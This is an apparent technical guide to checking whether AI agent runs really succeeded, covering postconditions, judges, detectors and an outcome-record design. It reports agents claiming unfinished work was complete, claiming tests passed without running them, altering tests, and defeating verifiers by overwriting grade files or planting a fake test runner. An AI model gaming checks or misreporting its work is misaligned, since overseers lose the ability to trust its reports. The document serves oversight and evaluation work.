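*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a study of current models, allows a more direct estimate. It tested nine models on 69 programming projects. Each project is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as moving a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language. The agent gets two to four hours per request and continues from its own earlier code. After each request, a *verifier*, a test program the agent can't see, grades the result in a separate container.

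Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the agent's last messages in a sample of 2,157 steps without being told the grade. In 52 percent of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26 percent, it named a specific problem and stopped anyway. The remaining failed steps either cited the time limit or had no final report. Among passed steps, 73 percent ended with a claim of completion that named no shortcoming.

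Suppose a wrapper's owner gives each run a 50 percent chance of success before reading its final message. Out of 200 such runs, 73 of the 100 that succeed and 52 of the 100 that fail end with a clean claim. Reading a clean claim should therefore raise the owner's estimate from 50 to about 58 percent (73 of 125). A run without a clean claim still has a 36 percent chance of having succeeded (27 of 75).

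In the benchmark itself the odds were worse than even, and they varied a lot by model.

| Model | Steps that passed | Steps that passed, given a clean claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% |

The same completion claim in a log can therefore be right three times in four with one model and less than one time in five with another. A team that has learned to trust its agent's reports would have to check their reliability again after switching models.

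Not all of these failed claims would seem false to a user. The verifier fails a step if a single check fails, and most verifiers also retest earlier work, so an agent can do what the latest request asks and still fail because of a bug from hours before. Steps passed 70.2 percent of the time after a passed step and 14.1 percent of the time after a failed one. When the task was to make code faster, 88.2 percent of the failed steps produced correct output but didn't beat the speed of a reference solution, so an agent that said it had made the program faster may have been telling the truth.

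Many other claims were plainly wrong, even though the agents had often tested their work first. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote an engine for laying out web pages that passed every public test but sized floating elements incorrectly. Only 2 of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. In a mail-server task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although this contradicted the standard in its workspace. Zeng and colleagues point out that such tests reflect the agent's own reading of the specification, so code based on a misreading still passes them. The main difference in the runs that passed was that the agents had compared their work with something independent, such as an official conformance suite or the original program's behaviour.

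Lack of time doesn't explain the failures either. Only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so most agents stopped with time to spare.

### Why dishonest shortcuts can be rare

Results on smaller tasks are more favourable. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents small repositories with a one-line instruction. Each repository had a proper solution, a shortcut that would make the work look finished, and a hidden check. Fourteen combinations of model and harness each completed 12 such runs. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

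The two studies count different things, so this result is consistent with the 52 percent. Parikh looked for agents that took a particular shortcut and presented it as the finished work. Zeng and colleagues counted every clean claim that was followed by any failed check. In a small repository, an agent can inspect the whole task in minutes and has few chances to make a mistake without noticing. A new version of a programming language involves thousands of details, so an agent can overlook some and sincerely report that it has finished.

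The small study also can't rule out a moderate rate of shortcuts. An agent that took the shortcut in 22 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of finishing 12 runs without taking it. But if the pattern holds, most false claims are mistakes rather than deception, and a prompt that asks the agent to be honest won't remove them.

### Having another model read the transcript

Many teams ask a second model, a *judge*, to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, with five prompts each. They were scored by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64, and giving that judge the full task specification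 didn't help.

The agent's tone apparently swayed the judges. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, they scored runs with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that reported failure, whatever the actual outcome. An agent that mistakenly reports issuing a refund will sound just as confident as one that issued it.

Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence. The judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, while the score measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. Runs in both groups had failed, so a judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would score 0.5.

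A judge can also mark successful runs as failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge customer-service runs without giving it any examples. It called 99 percent of them failures, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance. These results come from particular judges and simulated customers, so a stronger judge might do better, but a judge that sees only the transcript still can't check whether a refund was issued.

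### Postconditions

A *postcondition* is the wrapper's check of the state of the world after a run. Its result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its own work.

The simplest postcondition is that the expected files exist. Aident AI's *Codex Exec Exits 0 but No Image?* describes issue 37717 in the Codex tracker, in which a user asked version 0.147.0 of the Codex CLI for six images at given paths. Two images appeared in a default location, none of the six requested files existed, and Codex exited with 0. This is one user's report, retold by a company that promotes its own image service in the same post. The cause is unconfirmed, and the report mentions a timeout in a child process that may or may not be related. A loop checking the six paths would have detected the missing files regardless of the cause.

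Aident AI suggests a loop that fails if any file is missing or empty, and a second check that each file is an image. It also recommends keeping the partial output and asking Codex only for the missing files. If yesterday's images are still at the same paths, however, these checks pass even when today's run produced nothing. The wrapper should therefore delete old output before it starts the agent, or give each run a new directory.

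For the nightly job, the postconditions could look like this:

```bash
base=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
rm -f report.json
timeout -s INT -k 60s 28m agent "$prompt"
agent_code=$?

problems=()
jq -e '.changes | length > 0' report.json > /dev/null 2>&1 ||
  problems+=("report.json is missing or lists no changes")
git diff --quiet "$base" -- tests/ package.json ||
  problems+=("the agent changed the tests or the test command")
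timeout 20m npm test > final-test.log 2>&1 ||
  problems+=("the test suite did not pass")
```

The run would fail because the report was missing. The wrapper would also run the tests itself, which would show whether the rounding fix was correct. Nobody knew this in the original version.

The comparison with the starting commit guards against an agent making tests pass by editing them. OpenAI's older CI example gave Codex write access to the workspace, told it to make the smallest change that would make all tests pass, and reran the tests after it finished. Codex could have satisfied both the prompt and the test step by weakening an assertion. If a task legitimately involves changing tests, the wrapper can run both the old and new tests and leave any differences to a reviewer.

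Zeng and colleagues went much further, treating the agent's code as potentially hostile. They attacked their own early verifiers and found several ways to pass without doing the work. In one, a background process overwrote the file containing the grade. In another, a planted class replaced the test runner and reported every test as passing. Their verifiers now rebuild the program from source and run it under an account that can't write the grade or read the expected answers. They also fail a step if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should. An ordinary wrapper can easily adopt this last rule, which is useful because some test commands exit with 0 when they find no tests.

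When a task changes a database, the wrapper should query the database itself. For the $40 refund on order 5512, it would check that the order has exactly one refund, for $40. This catches both missing and duplicate refunds. The wrapper should also check that the run didn't change other orders, if that takes little extra work. tau2-bench can compare the entire final state because the correct state is known in advance. A company usually knows only part of the correct state, but the part that concerns money is often the easiest to specify.

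A wrapper can also compare the agent's claims with the harness's log of executed commands. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did. A useful rule is to accept a claim of passing tests only if the log shows a test command that ran after the last edit and exited with 0. This shows only that the claim has a basis, because the agent may have run the wrong tests. The wrapper also has to recognise the claim, and a search for fixed phrases will miss some wordings. But the check adds almost no overhead, and it works even when the wrapper can't rerun the tests.

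### Work that passes its checks and is still wrong

A postcondition covers only what somebody thought to check. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, collected 1,030 runs in which seven agent frameworks wrote or repaired security-sensitive Python code. They graded each patch on four levels:

- whether the code parses;
- whether it passes the available functional checks;
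- whether a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, finds a serious weakness;
- whether a score based on risky patterns suggests that an attacker could exploit it.

A manual review of the patches that passed the functional checks but failed on security confirmed that 170 were insecure, about 17 percent of all runs.

In one task, the agent had to fix code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker inject commands. The agent added an input length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

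A security scan would be a sensible extra postcondition for such tasks and would probably have flagged this patch. The 17 percent figure shouldn't be applied to current agents, because every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. That figure may also be too low for the systems studied, since the reviewers saw only patches that the automatic checks had flagged.

Some tasks have no easy check. If an agent reviews a module and reports no defects, confirming this takes another review. A wrapper can still check parts of the answer, such as whether every file named in a code review exists or every quotation in a summary appears in the source. These checks catch invented material but not omissions. To test for omissions, a team can plant a few known defects in a copy of the module and see whether the agent finds them, or have a person check a random sample of runs.

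### Detectors that look for suspicious runs

Another option is to train a statistical detector to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in tau2-bench transcripts. Flagging 10 percent of runs for review caught 72 percent of the false successes, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline runs did much worse on retail runs, and vice versa, so each new kind of task needs its own labelled examples.

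According to Advani, the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of reviewing. This comparison seems unfair, because the published precision and recall imply that about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10 percent of runs can find only about a fifth of the false successes. The classifier probably is better, since its AUROC is 0.83 against the judge's 0.64, but by less than the four-to-eight-fold figure suggests.

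Naagarajan and Streif's detector doesn't need labelled failures. It records the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes) before each action and measures how far they are from those in successful runs. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs generally don't provide. In the detector's main test, most failures were runs in which the agent gave up and handed the customer to a person. The detector was usually less accurate on arithmetic problems, where a failure was a confident wrong answer.

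Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. The table shows what the published precision implies for 1,000 runs if the detector is allowed to flag 10 percent of the successful runs.

| Failure rate | Failed runs | Failures detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 32 | 95 | 25% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review. A reviewer with time for 20 runs would check the 20 most suspicious. The detector would be a poor basis for an exit code. At a failure rate of 1 percent, a pipeline that stopped at every alarm would stop about 105 times in 1,000 runs, catching 6 failures and missing 4.

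## Designing and testing an outcome record

A wrapper that runs postconditions still has to combine their results with the exit code, the result message and the list of denied calls. If it computes the exit code in one place and the dashboard entry in another, the two can disagree. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives an example from Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. When the model provider reported an overload on every request, Crewroom sent 18 requests before giving up. The chat window never showed a count above "2 of 10", the log recorded 3 attempts, and the final message gave no number.

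An *outcome record* is a structured record of one run. The wrapper derives the exit code, the API response and the dashboard entry from it, so they don't contradict each other.

### The fields

| Field | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| `outcome` | The class of the run | `succeeded`, `failed`, `timed_out`, `cancelled`, `waiting`, `unverified` |
| `cause` | The most specific known reason | `turn_limit`, `expired_login`, `run_time_limit` |
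| `stage` | How far the run got | `before_launch`, `before_first_turn`, `model_request`, `tool_call`, `after_result` |
| `origin` | Where the cause lies | `agent`, `harness`, `infrastructure`, `caller`, `unknown` |
| `stop_requested` | Why the wrapper stopped the run, if it did | `timeout`, `user_cancelled`, `shutdown`, null |
| `exit_code`, `signal` | How the process ended | 0 and null, or null and 9 |
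| `terminal_state`, `stop_reason` | The original values from the harness and the model API | `error_max_turns`, `tool_use` |
| `input_complete`, `output_complete` | Whether all the text arrived | true, false, null if unknown |
| `tools_missing`, `denials` | Required tools that the agent lacked, and calls that the harness refused | lists of names |
| `postconditions` | The result of each check | `passed`, `failed`, `not_run` |
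| `side_effects` | Whether the run changed anything outside its workspace | `none`, `possible`, `confirmed` |
| `retry` | What the caller can do next | `new_run`, `resume`, `check_first`, `no` |
| `versions` | The wrapper, the harness and the model | version strings |
| `log` | Where the full log is | a path |

The wrapper observes most of these values directly but infers `outcome`, `cause`, `origin` and `retry`. These inferences can be wrong, so the wrapper should store the observed values unchanged. The team can then reclassify old runs if someone finds a mistake in the inference rules.

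`origin` is the hardest field to fill in. A run may exhaust its memory because it was given too little or because the agent wasted it. The wrapper should write `unknown` unless it has evidence, since a wrong guess would mislead whoever investigates.

Qoder advises developers to record whether a failure happened before initialization, during a tool call or after a result. The `stage` field holds this information, which helps the caller decide whether to retry. For example, a run that failed before its first turn can't have called any tools.

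Later failures need more care because a lost reply can leave it unclear whether a request took effect, as with the $40 refund. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested such cases with three model families, varying only the tool interface for the same task and injected failure. Interfaces that described side effects or made repeated requests safe reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. The wrapper's caller needs the same information, so `retry` should be `check_first` unless `side_effects` is `none`.

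The `versions` field should contain the model that the harness reports having used, which can differ from the configured one.

A wrapper can crash too, so it should write a record before launching the agent, with `outcome` set to `failed` and `cause` set to `wrapper_died`, and replace the file when the run ends. If the wrapper crashes before then, the original failure record remains.

In the repaired nightly job, the wrapper is a short Python program, because Bash merges exit codes and signals into one number. It interrupts the agent after 28 minutes and then checks the work itself. If the test suite is as slow as in the original job, the record could look like this:

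```json
{
  "run_id": "nightly-0412",
  "outcome": "timed_out",
  "cause": "run_time_limit",
  "stage": "tool_call",
  "origin": "unknown",
  "stop_requested": "timeout",
  "exit_code": 130,
  "signal": null,
  "terminal_state": "aborted_tools",
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "input_complete": true,
  "output_complete": true,
  "tools_missing": [],
  "denials": [],
  "postconditions": {
    "report_exists": "failed",
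    "tests_unchanged": "passed",
    "test_suite": "passed"
  },
  "side_effects": "none",
  "retry": "resume",
  "versions": {"wrapper": "1.4", "harness": "2.1", "model": "example-model-3"},
  "log": "/var/log/agent/nightly-0412/"
}
```

In the original job, the team saw a green mark and a message that the rounding bug was fixed. Now the job is red, and the record shows that the fix passes the tests and only the report is missing. Someone can resume the session and ask for the report without repeating the work. The origin of the failure is unknown because the agent may have wasted time, the machine may have been slow, or the time limit may have been too short.

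### From the evidence to an outcome

The function below returns the outcome and the cause. `r.state` is a simplified version of the harness's final status, which a function like `run_status` computes for the Claude Agent SDK. `r.error` is the specific error the harness reported, if any.

```python
def classify(r):
    if not r.launched:
        return "failed", r.error or "not_launched"
    if r.stop_requested == "timeout":
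        return "timed_out", "run_time_limit"
    if r.stop_requested:
        return "cancelled", r.stop_requested
    if r.signal:
        return "failed", "killed_from_outside"
    if r.exit_code != 0:
        return "failed", r.error or "nonzero_exit"
    if r.terminal_records != 1:
        return "failed", "no_single_terminal_record"
    if r.state == "waiting":
        return "waiting", "needs_caller"
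    if r.state != "finished":
        return "failed", r.error or r.state
    if not (r.input_complete and r.output_complete):
        return "failed", "incomplete_or_unknown"
    if r.tools_missing:
        return "failed", "tools_missing"
    checks = list(r.postconditions.values())
    if "failed" in checks:
        return "failed", "postcondition"
    if not checks or "not_run" in checks:
        return "unverified", "no_complete_check"
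    return "succeeded", None
```

A run reaches the last line only if the agent started, nobody stopped it, no signal killed it, it exited with 0 and it left one readable terminal record with a good state. The input and output must also be complete, the required tools must be present, and every postcondition must have passed. Missing values never count as good ones. For example, if the wrapper can't determine whether the input arrived in full, `input_complete` is null and the run fails.

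A run is `unverified` if it looks fine but nobody has established whether the work is done, either because the job has no postconditions or because one of them couldn't run. A failed postcondition takes precedence over one that didn't run. In *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents that change stored data, an established violation likewise stands even if an unrelated fact is missing. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, labels a run inconclusive if the run lacks records needed for the verdict and has shown no sign of unsafe behaviour.

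Small changes to the nightly job lead to different outcomes.

| What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The time limit expires during the agent's last test run | `timed_out` |
| The agent finishes in time but forgets the report | `failed` |
| The agent finishes, but the wrapper's own test run exceeds its 20 minutes | `unverified` |
| The agent finishes and all three checks pass | `succeeded` |

The wrapper should collect all the evidence even after one check fails. For example, the nightly job checks its postconditions after a timeout, which is how the team learns that the fix works. Before collecting evidence, the wrapper should make sure that no process from the run is still writing files. Joshi found that in 15 of 88 test runs of Crewroom, processes started by tools were still alive one second after the harness exited.

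An agent can complete some tasks correctly without changing anything. Wang gives the example of an instruction to update a record only if nobody else has modified it. If somebody has, the agent should leave the record unchanged, and a postcondition that checks only for the update would mark a correct run as failed.

The early checks take little work and can catch many failures. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build or extend other agents and then ran the results on new cases. Among agents built from scratch, 157 of 270 runs failed a basic validity check, nearly all because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. A postcondition is needed to catch failures like that of one extended agent, which passed every validity check but left four of its five required kinds of output empty and declared its run complete.

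### Why timeouts and signals come before exit codes

A run succeeds only if every check passes, so changing the order of the checks wouldn't turn a failed run into a successful one. It would change how the wrapper classifies the failure, which can matter just as much when a non-zero exit code is sometimes the correct result.

*Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (Alquwayfili, 2026) describes a test in which coding agents had to change a file-signing program to use ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The new program had to return exit code 1 for an invalid signature and 3 for malformed input. A checker then ran 40 tests on each program, including some with altered signatures that the program should reject.

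A program returns a non-zero exit code both when it rejects an altered signature and when it crashes on one, so a checker that relies on the exit code alone could count a crash as a correct rejection. Alquwayfili's checker therefore looks for timeouts, signals and failures of the program's Go runtime before it interprets the exit code.

An agent wrapper has the same problem if the agent's CLI uses a specific exit code for unfinished work. Cancellations are a more common case. If somebody cancels a run and the harness exits with 130, a wrapper that checks the exit code first will report a failure, and a scheduler may then restart the run.

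The exit code may also show no sign of a cancellation. In three tests, Joshi pressed Ctrl+C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but the command ran to the end and the harness then exited with 0. To show what happened, the wrapper would have had to record the stop request before sending the signal. The published results cover only Joshi's own harness, and no second person scored them, but other harnesses could easily behave this way.

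*EnvOS* (2026), a framework for testing agents that operate computers, uses a similar order for whole runs. It checks whether a run was valid before scoring the agent's work, so a faulty test setup doesn't count as the agent's failure.

Checking the exit code before the terminal record has one drawback. A turn limit may produce both a non-zero exit code and a terminal record that names the limit, and a wrapper that read only the exit code would lose that explanation. The function above therefore uses the exit code to determine the class, but takes the cause from the harness's error if there is one.

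### Exit codes, API responses and batch summaries

With the record complete, the exit code is a simple lookup.

| Outcome | Exit code |
|---|---|
| `succeeded` | 0 |
| `failed` | 80 |
| `timed_out` | 81 |
| `cancelled` | 82 |
| `waiting` | 83 |
| `unverified` | 84 |

The choice of exit codes in the eighties is arbitrary, but Gemini CLI, Kiro and GNU `timeout` document no codes in that range, and Bash's codes for signals are above 128. The wrapper never returns the agent's own exit code, so the agent's codes can't be confused with the wrapper's. The record keeps the agent's code. CLI Agent Spec recommends repeating a program's exit code in its JSON error output, which helps if a pipe or a badly written script has lost the original.

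An API can return the outcome record without secrets or the full log, and use the HTTP status to describe only the request. If the API also returns a Boolean such as `ok`, it should be true only when the run's terminal state is `succeeded`.

A summary of several runs should give the number of successes *k*, the total *n* and the causes of the rest:

```
14 of 20 runs succeeded
 2 unverified: no postcondition
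 1 failed: turn limit
 1 failed: report.json missing
 1 failed: not launched, disk full
 1 timed out: run time limit
```

The total number of runs in the summary has to come from a list that the batch runner wrote before starting the first run. If the runner counted records instead, a run that left no record would be left out of the total, and the summary for a batch of 20 might read "14 of 19". *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for verifying the evidence behind agent evaluations, also commits to a set in advance so that omissions are visible.

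The total should also include runs that ended in an error. *ZeroGate* (2026) tests a system that decides whether an agent's actions may proceed. If the system crashes on an action it should refuse, the action doesn't happen, but the crash is not a correct refusal. *ZeroGate* keeps these cases in the denominator and reports their number separately.

When someone resumes an interrupted batch, the runner has to select which old records to keep. *AgentS4D* reuses a record only if it has a usable task status, a conclusive safety verdict and no run error.

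### A review system that accepted failed reviews

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* shows what can go wrong when a record lacks one of these fields. It studies OpenTerminalAgent, a program that runs coding agents from several providers. After one agent answers, an agent from another provider can review the answer, but the review is advisory and can't change the code.

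In a pilot with 20 pairs of answers and reviews, eight reviews contained a finding that would have substantively improved the answer. The other twelve didn't, so the researchers wanted to know whether a small model could predict which reviews to skip. Recording a failed review as "nothing found" would make skipping look safer than it is, so they defined six conditions for a valid review and injected faults to test those conditions.

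| Condition | What it requires | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Separate resource pools | The reviewer draws on a different provider's allowance | Both agents share one |
| Limited lifetime | The review ends at its deadline or on cancellation | A reviewer that doesn't read its input; a cancellation |
| Restricted capabilities | The reviewer can't change the repository | Launch options that allow writing |
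| Complete input | The reviewer gets the whole text | Text cut at four lengths |
| Usable result or typed failure | There is a verdict or a named error | Empty or malformed output; a verdict followed by a non-zero exit |
| Lasting evidence | The records allow a later check of each attempt | Exit status missing when a defect came to light |

Most of the tests used simulated reviewer processes and an artificial text of 300,000 characters. In one group, the reviewer received 1, 50 or 99 percent of the text, or all but one character, and then returned a plausible verdict with no findings. An earlier version of the program had accepted all four as completed reviews. The repaired version reports `input_delivery_failed` in every case.

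Another group of tests cancelled the review while the program was sending the input, reading the output or reaping the process. The program handled the first two cases correctly, but it accepted the review's verdict if the cancellation came during reaping, when the output had already arrived. It now keeps checking for cancellation and the deadline until it accepts the verdict.

The deadline tests used a limit of one second. Output that arrived at 0.8 seconds counted as complete, and output that arrived at 1.0 or 1.2 seconds counted as a timeout. The researchers note that the result at exactly one second depends on how the operating system schedules the processes, so a test suite should accept either result there.

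The defect that set the study back most appeared only after the main study had begun. If a reviewer produced a well-formed verdict and then exited with a non-zero code, the program counted the review as complete. By then the researchers had 25 formal observations and two pending ones. They hadn't stored the exit status of each attempt, so they couldn't tell whether the defect had affected any of them. Although all 27 records might have been fine, the researchers excluded them from the analysis of whether skipping works, kept them for auditing, and started again from zero. By 7 October 2026 they had eight new observations.

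Each attempt's record now includes the exit status, the reason the run ended, the start and end times, any cancellation, and whether the input and output were complete. It also includes the model the CLI reported and hashes of the main source files. If a required field is missing or has the wrong value, the attempt doesn't count.

It makes sense to reject a well-formed verdict because of an exit code, and it also made sense for Alquwayfili to grade whatever code an agent had left in its workspace, however the run had ended. Tests can establish whether code works regardless of what happened to the process that wrote it, but there is no such test for a verdict that finds no defects. The only evidence for that verdict is that the review ran properly.

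The study doesn't show how often these defects occur in practice. Each synthetic case ran once per type of reviewer, and all the runs used a single implementation, which one of the researchers develops and whose source code isn't public. The defects are still useful as test cases because other wrappers also send long inputs, reap processes and read exit codes.

### Testing the classification with injected faults

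A test suite for the outcome record deliberately triggers each fault and checks that it is recorded under the expected class. The last column lists especially harmful misclassifications.

| Fault | Expected class | Forbidden class |
|---|---|---|
| One character of the input is missing | `failed` | `succeeded` |
| The agent rejects a misspelt option | `failed` | `timed_out` |
| Someone cancels while the wrapper reaps the process | `cancelled` | `succeeded`, `failed` |
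| The result arrives shortly after the deadline | `timed_out` | `succeeded` |
| Another program sends SIGKILL | `failed` | `timed_out` |
| The agent prints a valid answer and exits with 1 | `failed` | `succeeded` |
| The agent exits with 0 but leaves no terminal record | `failed` | `succeeded`, `unverified` |
| The terminal record contains an unknown state | `failed` | `succeeded` |
| The model's response stream closes without a stop reason | `failed` | `succeeded` |
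| A required tool server doesn't start | `failed` | `succeeded` |
| An expected file is missing | `failed` | `succeeded`, `unverified` |
| A postcondition crashes | `unverified` | `succeeded`, `failed` |
| None | `succeeded` | every other class |

The closed-stream row comes from Crewroom, which stored a response whose stream had closed as complete and exited with 0. The no-fault row is necessary because a classifier that always returns `failed` would pass most of the other tests. Alquwayfili likewise used correct programs to confirm that the checker accepts good work, along with 16 controls for errors such as a program that accepts every signature.

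A scripted stand-in for the agent can produce most of these faults in milliseconds. For faults in the connection to a model, Joshi ran a relay between the harness and a real provider. The relay could delay a response, cut it off or return an overload error.

The test should also confirm that the fault occurred. If the injector is set to break the fifth tool call and the agent makes only four, the fault never fires, and a correct `succeeded` looks like a false success. The agent may also fail for an unrelated reason, which makes the test appear to pass. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in multi-agent systems, writes each fault that fires to a separate record.

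Tests can also be faulty, so Joshi planted small mistakes in a copy of the harness, such as changing a retry rule's value from four to three, and checked whether any test failed. A team could similarly delete one line of `classify` at a time and rerun the tests. If every test still passes without the exit-code check, the suite has no case in which the exit code is the only sign of failure.

### What a clean series of tests establishes

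Suppose a wrapper reports a false success in a fraction *p* of failed runs. If *n* independent failed runs are drawn at random, the chance of seeing no false success at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean trials, a team can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean trials for a rate below 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

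A small series of trials can easily miss a rare fault. If the fault's true rate is 1 in 1,000, 313 trials will miss it about 73 percent of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this calculation for harmful model outputs.

The fault table gives no such bound. Somebody chose its cases because they seemed important, so they aren't a random sample of what happens in use. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time, so running thirteen cases 100 times each produces 1,300 results but no more evidence about the error rate than running them once. *ZeroGate* reports no wrongly approved actions among 1,360 test inputs. A standard formula would put the rate of wrong approvals below 0.28 percent, but the paper points out that this doesn't bound the error rate in deployment, because the inputs were written for the test and are related to one another.

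To get a bound, a team has to choose the task, the fault and the moment at random for each trial. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an injector that introduces faults with fixed probabilities. Its mild setting includes timeouts (3 percent), corrupt output (2 percent) and partial writes (1 percent). If the team stores the random seed, it can repeat any trial that went wrong.

Even then, the bound applies only to the mix of faults that the injector produces. Suppose 300 random failures lead to no false success, and 10 percent of real runs fail. If the real failures resemble the injected ones, at most about 0.1 percent of all runs are false successes. The true rate could be much higher if real failures include a kind that nobody thought to inject. Hand-picked cases therefore remain useful, because they can cover faults that random trials would seldom produce.

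If a trial reveals a false success, the team should repair the wrapper and restart the trial count from zero, because the earlier trials tested the unrepaired version.

### What the record costs

Strict classification rejects some good work. In Alquwayfili's tests of the Qwen3.8 model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, 36 of 40 attempts produced a program that passed every check, but only 27 attempts ended with the agent submitting its work. The other 13 included all four failures and nine good programs, which came from runs that had stopped at a limit or after unreadable responses. The function above would have labelled those nine, a quarter of the good programs, as failures. With a window of 32,000 tokens, no agent submitted its work, so the function would have labelled all four good programs as failures.

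Such false alarms are easy to find in the record because they appear as failed runs in which every postcondition passed. A team whose checks are as thorough as Alquwayfili's could accept these runs automatically. If the checks are weaker, a person should review the run first, since an interrupted agent may have left half-finished changes that no check covers.

The six outcomes and their causes also need maintenance. New causes appear whenever a vendor adds an error, but they are harmless if callers act on the outcome and only display the cause. A new outcome is more disruptive, because every caller needs a rule for it. The list of outcomes should therefore stay short, and callers should treat any unfamiliar outcome as a failure. A simple test can confirm that each outcome has an exit code and a dashboard label.

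Many callers will continue to distinguish only zero from non-zero exit codes. This works for `succeeded` and `failed`, but neither code suits `unverified`. If an unverified run exits with a non-zero code, a nightly summary with no postcondition shows as failed every morning, and people soon ignore it. If it exits with 0, the caller can't tell it from a run whose work was checked.

A non-zero exit code is the safer default for unverified results. A team that accepts unchecked results from a particular job can set an option such as `--allow-unverified`, which changes the exit code to 0 but leaves the recorded outcome unchanged. Writing a small postcondition is often better. For a nightly log summary, the wrapper could check that every line quoted in the summary appears in the logs.
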